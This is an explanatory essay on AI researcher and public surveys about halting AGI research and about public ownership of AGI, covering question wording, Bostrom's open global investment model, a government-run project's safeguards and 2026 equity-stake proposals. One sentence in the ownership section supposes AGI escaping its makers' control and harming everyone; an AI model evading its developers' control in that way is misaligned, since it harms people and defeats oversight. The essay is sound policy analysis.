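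Researchers who worry about catastrophe do not necessarily support a halt. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Views also differed by occupation. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, safety researchers averaged 1.86, while academics and engineers both averaged close to 3. A survey with many academics and few safety specialists, as AAAI's probably was, would likely show more opposition to a halt than one with the opposite mix.

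Opinion may have changed since the AAAI survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

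That does not contradict AAAI's result, because "slowing or stopping" combines two answers, and someone who wants to slow down may still oppose a halt. The share is still well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, and although the questions were worded differently, the gap probably reflects some real change.

### How the wording shapes the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of the 2025 panel, refused to take part in Grace's survey. He objected that many of its questions started from the perspective of existential risk, and that some asked researchers to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection and notes that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement many of whose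 members worry about catastrophic AI.

Forecasts in the survey by Grace and her colleagues depended on how the question was worded. The median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). When researchers were asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

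Dietterich's objection also applies to AAAI's halt question, although the bias may run in the opposite direction. The question assumes that AGI research is a separate activity that somebody could stop, and that researchers could eventually achieve full control. Someone who rejects either assumption has no good answer available and would probably oppose the halt. So would someone who wants only a short pause, or who wants to stop training but not research. Because the proposal had several demanding parts, and an objection to any of them was enough for a "no", AAAI probably found more opposition than a question about a milder pause would have.

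Respondents who opposed a halt may still have favored government regulation, since the two views are compatible. In the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, 61% of those who answered on the topic chose regulation as a key way to deal with AI safety, though they may not be the same people who answered on AGI.

SiliconANGLE reports that 64% of the 2,000 US adults in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll wanted work on superhuman AI suspended until it is proven safe, or banned outright. This figure combines two positions in favour of stopping, whereas AAAI's wording grouped different positions in favour of continuing, so the two surveys are biased in opposite directions. The poll also concerned superhuman AI, not research aimed at AGI, and "proven safe" may have seemed a more ordinary requirement than full control. The public is probably more willing than researchers to stop, but comparing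 the 64% of the public in favour with the 70% of AAAI respondents against greatly exaggerates the difference.

American polls from 2026 support a more modest conclusion. Hendrix compared five national polls and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded its question differently. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said "too fast" and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The 64% measures concern about speed and is separate from the identical figure for suspending superhuman AI.

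How many people support a halt depends on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Some of those voters may have thought of a pause as a way of slowing down, but hardly anyone could have read AAAI's open-ended halt that way.

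## Who should own AGI

If work on AGI continues, a private company may well be the first to build it. In the AAAI survey, 82% of respondents wanted privately developed AGI to be publicly owned. They could have meant several things by "publicly owned", and policies based on those different meanings could conflict.

### What "publicly owned" can mean

Suppose that a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange builds AGI. Its founders own some of the shares, and pension funds and other investors own the rest. A respondent who wanted public ownership could have had any of these outcomes in mind:

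| Meaning | What changes at the company | Who gets the profits | Who decides how people use the AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The government takes over the company or acquires shares in it | The treasury, in proportion to its stake | The government, if it has most of the votes |
| Ownership by an international body | Member countries take it over together | The member countries | Their representatives |
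| Shares traded on a stock exchange | Nothing | The shareholders | The board, and shareholders with enough votes |
| Open release | It publishes the model for anyone to run | Anyone who can build a business on it | Each user |
| Regulation without ownership | Officials license and inspect it | The shareholders | The company, within limits that officials set |

Some respondents may have read "publicly owned" as "listed on a stock exchange". Americans often use the phrase this way, and more than half of the respondents were from North America. In this sense Google's AI is already publicly owned, because anyone can buy shares in its parent company, Alphabet. The phrase "private entities" in AAAI's question makes this reading less likely, since the natural contrast is with the state, but some people use "private" to mean unlisted.

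Open release is a more plausible reading among researchers, many of whom share their own code. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes "public AI" as AI that public institutions develop or support to serve society, with an emphasis on open source. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a government that took over AGI to keep it away from terrorists would be very unlikely to publish it.

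Regulation fits The Decoder's phrase "publicly controlled" better than it fits AAAI's wording, but a government can have extensive control over companies without owning them. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the US government typically owns no part of defence companies such as Lockheed Martin. It still has great power over them because it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what they can share with foreigners and places its own staff in their factories.

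The 82% could therefore include someone who wants the US government to take over the company, someone who thinks no single government should have AGI, and someone content with the company as it is. AAAI's summary of the answers, which Gizmodo quotes, lists "benefit-sharing" among the researchers' priorities. If that was what most of them wanted, a tax on the company's profits might satisfy them without a change of owner.

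### Taking AGI from the company that built it

State ownership would require a transfer from the company that built the AGI. Governments normally pay for property they take, and the US Constitution requires "just compensation". The price matters because companies would consider it when deciding whether to build AGI.

Suppose that an attempt costs *K*, succeeds with probability *q* and, if it succeeds, produces something worth *V*. If the state then takes it and pays a fraction *c* of its value, the attempt is worth making only when

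*qcV* > *K*, or *c* > *K*/(*qV*).

With a cost of $500 billion, a 10% chance of success and a value of $10 trillion, *c* must be above one half, so the state would have to pay more than $5 trillion. If it only refunded the $500 billion, investors would get back $50 billion on average, a tenth of what they put in. Income from weaker models along the way would lower the threshold, but the state would still face a trade-off, because a higher price strengthens the incentive to build and leaves less of the wealth to spread beyond the existing shareholders.

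A company could also stop just short of AGI, or deny having reached it. Because AGI has no agreed definition, a court would have trouble proving the company wrong.

Someone who thinks companies are developing AGI too fast might want public ownership partly because it would discourage investment by making it less profitable to build AGI first. But public ownership would slow careful companies as well as reckless ones, and companies in countries without such a rule would continue.

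### The arguments for and against public ownership

One argument for public ownership is that AGI could harm everyone if it escapes its makers' control, including people who never bought a share or used the product, so everyone should have a say in how it is built. One reply is that a public owner can be reckless too, and that the law has other ways to make a company pay for the dangers it creates. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one commenter suggests holding AGI companies liable for near misses and requiring them to carry insurance, since the damages could exceed what they can afford. This might work for accidents that society survives, but an insurer could not pay out after a catastrophe that destroyed it too.

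A second argument is that a company whose systems could do most jobs better than people could acquire enormous influence over the economy and politics, and voters cannot dismiss its board. *Advocating for Public Ownership of Future AGI* warns of this influence and adds that, in fairness, AI should be everyone's heritage because developers train it on knowledge accumulated throughout human history. The fairness argument is probably too broad, since every new drug also draws on shared knowledge and few people think the state should own all drugs. It does support giving the public a share of the proceeds, which a government could do through taxes.

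The argument about power also applies to governments. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and the military, which would make a coup easier. Democratic control may not extend to a secret project. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. Supporters of public ownership can reply that a company with the same technology would be just as dangerous, and that a democracy at least has elections and courts. That is a good reason to have strong institutions around a public project, but a government that wanted to abuse AGI would have a strong incentive to weaken them.

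State ownership could also worsen rivalry between countries. China might well treat an AGI owned by the US government as a weapon, though it already has reason to worry about American companies, since Washington can restrict their exports and demand their help. An international owner would address the rivalry more directly, but governments would have to agree on it in time, and staff from many countries would make it hard to keep dangerous models secret.

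*On the Need for an AI Public Option* proposes that the US government fund and direct its own program to develop widely reusable models. This would suit people who mainly want an alternative to private AI. Companies would keep what they built, so their incentives would suffer much less. However, the public option would not settle AAAI's question, because a company that reached AGI first would still own it.

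### Bostrom's case for widely held private shares

Bostrom wants to spread ownership of AGI as widely as possible without giving it to a state. In the open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government still regulates the companies and can stop an unsafe release, but it promises not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

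In the fullest version, a single American "AGI Corp" leads the field, and foreign governments can invest in it, perhaps up to 20% per country. The company spreads its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would shut down if too many governments stopped sending an approval signal.

Bostrom prefers this model for three main reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike a new institution for AGI. Investors in many countries, including rivals of the United States, would have a stake in the company's success and a reason to defend its independence. And the model is close enough to the present arrangement that governments could adopt it quickly. Bostrom thinks an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be slower to set up and would need massive public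 funding.

However, wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example of the model, which he says is only an illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders' shares made up 1% of the total and carried 1,000 votes each, and all other shares carried one, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but founders who want to keep control would have little reason to agree.

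He also argues that a nationalized American project would distribute ownership less equally than private shares do, because it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares.

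Private shares would include more people than nationalization would, but they would also give the very rich a larger part of AGI. In the American project, 4.2% of the world's people would own equal parts of AGI, so 1% could own at most 24%. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom expects shares to be even more concentrated than wealth. Taxes could correct some of this. According to the comment thread on Bostrom's paper, tax rates near 100% would be confiscation and so incompatible with the model, but lower rates would still allow plenty of redistribution.

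"Publicly owned" could mean that everyone can buy shares in AGI or that the state takes it over, so respondents who wanted either could have given the same answer. Bostrom's model fits the first meaning but rules out the second, which he wants governments to renounce.

### A government-run project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a single American project under direct government control, which Bostrom hopes to avoid. She takes no position on whether the government should create one. Private companies may need the government's help either way, because a RAND report she cites found that they may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

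Her proposals, based partly on interviews with experts, show how much a public owner would still have to do to make AGI safe. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities through protected channels, and both they and the leadership could order an emergency pause. Before moving to the next stage, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to approve the training of a new model and would limit how far AI could take over the research. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, follow rivals' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

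Most of these safeguards would make sense in a private company too. The main advantage of a government project is that Congress could make them binding, and the main weakness is that a president in a hurry might ignore them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to stay willing to abandon the race if its staff find they cannot build AGI safely. That would be difficult for a government that had started the project to beat China.

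Such a project might not require the state to own the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government might use the act to monopolize the computing power needed for the largest training runs, although lawyers dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts.

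### Proposals for public stakes in 2026

American politicians began to discuss a much smaller form of public ownership in 2026. In June, President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) describes the idea of public stakes as a rare point of agreement between Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to go further.

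The following month, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. It would give the public some of the gains but very little control, since other shareholders would still own 95%.

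A government stake in a company might even weaken control, because a government that profits from the company's growth has a reason to regulate it gently. Supporters see political benefits as well as financial ones. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

*Public ownership of AI?* (Euronews, 2026) uses "public ownership" in its headline to describe US officials' interest in a stake. Some AAAI respondents may have used the term just as loosely, but many of those who wanted AGI to be publicly owned would presumably reject a 5% stake as far too small.

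### What other surveys say

The AAAI survey may be the only survey of AI experts with a question about who should own AGI. GovAI's survey was about companies' safety practices rather than ownership.

The nearest evidence is a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Respondents chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "None of the above". Among people who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

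Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but someone who distrusted every institution on the list would naturally choose it too. Most respondents wanted oversight of advanced AI, with 78% rating its importance at least six out of ten and 48% rating it ten. For each extra point, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%.

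These answers are about who should operate AGI, and the owner could be someone else. A government could own AGI and pay a company to run it, as it does with some nuclear laboratories. Still, enthusiasm for the US government was so low that 82% of the American public probably would not endorse outright state ownership. AI researchers may think differently, but the RAND results are a reason not to assume that most of the 82% in the AAAI survey had state ownership in mind.

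### Why someone might want public ownership but oppose a halt

If the same people answered both questions, at least

82% + 70% − 100% = 52%

wanted public ownership and opposed a halt. Only 18% did not favour public ownership. Even if all of them opposed a halt, they would account for just 18 of the 70 percentage points, and the other 52 must have come from people who wanted both. That is 74% of the opponents of a halt. The overlap could be as high as 70% of all respondents, if every opponent of a halt favoured public ownership.

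The true minimum could be lower if many respondents answered one question and skipped the other.

A researcher can consistently oppose a halt to work on AGI and want AGI to be publicly owned if a company builds it. Someone might think that AGI would do a great deal of good and, for that reason, not want a few shareholders to keep most of the benefits. Another might support a halt in principle but think it unenforceable, as RTInsights says some of the majority did. For that person, public ownership could be the next best option, because a government that owned the leading company could at least order it to stop.

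Opposing a halt while supporting state ownership of AGI is harder to defend for someone who opposed the halt because they think governments should not interfere in research. State ownership would give a government far more say over AGI than most regulation does. It could also slow the research this person wants to continue, if companies expected the state to take AGI and pay them less than they had spent trying to build it.
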